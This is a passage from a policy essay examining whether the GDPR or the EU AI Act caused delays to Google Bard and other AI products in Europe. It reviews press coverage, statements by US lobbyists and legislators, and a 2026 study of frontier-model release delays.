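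Other writers named the cause correctly once it was public. In *Google brings Bard A.I. to Europe and Brazil*, Meyer (2023) attributed the earlier wait to the DPC. In *Bard, Google's AI arrived in the EU among concerns*, Calviño (2023) wrote that the AI law was not yet in effect and that existing rules had affected Bard. Counting Cato, CEPA and Schwaiger, five pieces attributed the June postponement to existing rules, while two invoked the AI Act after the DPC had spoken. These are too few to measure how widespread the mistake was, but they give no reason to call it common.

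### Lobbyists and legislators

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, didn't mention Bard when it had an obvious opportunity to. On 27 July 2023, two weeks after Bard's EU launch, its officials Heiber and Helzer (2023) attacked "Europe's overregulation" and listed the AI Act among the laws they objected to. They cited an open letter in which executives from more than 150 companies warned that the Act could make Europe miss the AI revolution.

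Two years later, American legislators were using the GDPR as a warning about the AI Act. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) records a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025, held while Congress was debating a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws. The chairman, Gus Bilirakis, said the AI Act suffered from many of the "innovation chilling effects we saw with the GDPR". John Joyce, another Republican, called the Act "a stark example of regulation going too far". Lori Trahan, a Democrat, answered that Europe's technology laws were imperfect but that Europeans "at least" had "the guts to do something". None of the three mentioned Bard or any other delayed product in their opening statements.

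Bilirakis's comparison is more careful than blaming the AI Act for Bard's delay, since he treated the GDPR and the AI Act as separate laws and used the first to argue about the second. But he gave no examples, so his listeners had no way to check what the GDPR had discouraged or whether the AI Act would do the same.

### From Bard to the AI Act

The argument that runs through the loosest of these pieces has three steps:

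1. Bard reached the EU later than other markets.
2. EU law caused the delay.
3. The AI Act is another EU law on technology, so it will cause more delays.

Bard did arrive late in the EU. EU law explains the month of delay after mid-June, but nobody has shown that it explains why Google left the EU out in May.

Even if EU law explained the whole delay, that wouldn't be enough to show that the AI Act will delay launches. The delay would be direct evidence for that prediction if the Act had caused it. Because the GDPR held up Bard, the delay supports the prediction only by analogy, on the assumption that the Act will affect launches as the GDPR did.

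The analogy has some merit. Both the GDPR and the AI Act require documentation from companies and carry large fines, and problems with documentation delayed Bard in June 2023. Having to prepare documents for two laws gives a company more possible causes of delay. But it can prepare both sets at once, and it may avoid a delay altogether if it gives the regulator more notice than Google did.

Better arguments about the AI Act come from its own text. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 article in the economics journal Intereconomics, Zach Meyers points out that the Commission can add new uses to the Act's high-risk category, so an investor could fund a product that later faces unexpected duties. Meyers, of the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, also worries that authorities in different countries will interpret the Act differently, as they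 did the GDPR. That worry applies less to a model like Bard's, because the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models across the EU.

Identifying the law correctly as the GDPR therefore removes one piece of the critics' evidence about the AI Act. Their complaint about the burden of regulation is unaffected, because the GDPR is also EU regulation, and they can still argue that its benefits did not justify a month without Bard.

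### What a month bought

Defenders of the regulator can answer that a month was a short wait, and that users got clearer privacy information and more control over their conversations in return. CEPA quotes Vera Jourová, the commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepting that products might reach Europe "one, two months, half a year later" so that officials could be sure the products benefited people. CEPA itself thought European consumers would suffer in the short run but might end up with safer products.

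Critics can point to Britain, where the regulator asked for a risk assessment without people losing access to Bard. But a company has more reason to fix its notices quickly when a launch in 27 countries depends on it. People who agree on every date could still reasonably disagree about whether clearer notices were worth a month without a chatbot.

The reply is also about one product from one very rich company. Google could afford lawyers and could wait a month, and Bard did arrive in Europe. Its case doesn't show what happens to a small company in the same position, or how many products never come to Europe.

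### Later delays and the laws behind them

American companies have held back several AI products from the EU since Bard, and the AI Act is not the main law behind the best-known cases:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, 2024 | Meta paused the launch | GDPR |
| Grok, 2024 | X stopped training on Europeans' data but kept offering the chatbot | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple held the features back at first | Digital Markets Act |
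| Siri AI, 2026 | Apple said it would not offer the app on iPhones and iPads | Digital Markets Act |

*Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy* (Meyer, 2024) traced the Meta and X cases to the GDPR. Meta claimed there was no point in offering its assistant in Europe without European data to train on. X faced a similar dispute over training data under the same law but kept Grok available.

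The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. In June 2026 Apple blamed it for Siri AI's absence from the EU, saying the Commission's interpretation would give other companies' assistants access to user data without proper protection. According to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), a Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the law prohibited new products. As with Bard, the two sides could disagree about whether a company's choice under legal pressure amounted to a ban or a business decision.

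The AI Act is harder to link to the delay of a particular product. CEPA suggested that the Act's limits on emotion recognition might affect ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, but OpenAI later launched the feature in Europe. In *Innovation Gap*, Burke (2025) listed Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's video tool Sora and products from Meta and Apple as held back by Europe's "stringent legal landscape", but did not say which law had delayed which product. Burke also noted that Sora was unavailable in the UK, where the AI Act does not apply.

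Meyers wrote that technology firms "appear" to have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the AI Act. He named no firm or product and cited no source. He was writing before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so any such delay would have come from the Act's first bans or from companies preparing for later rules. Such delays could well have happened, but his article doesn't establish that they did.

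The broadest evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. It examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% were released later in the EU than in the United States, or not released there at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%. The researchers used public sources to judge the likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly where companies trained models on personal data. The researchers found "no strong evidence" that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases.

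This supports the critics' view that EU regulation delays products, but weakens their claim that the AI Act was the cause. It also suggests that the wording of a law only partly explains the delays, since the EU and UK have similar privacy laws but different rates of delay. GovAI attributed the gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

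In a news article about the study, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) still listed the AI Act among the reasons companies most often give for European delays, but gave no example of a late release that a company had attributed to the Act.

GovAI's finding doesn't show what effect the AI Act will have. Its data cover only the first ten months of the duties for general-purpose models and end before August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing them. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. Delays were becoming less common, though, and GovAI found no publicly released model that its maker had delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026.
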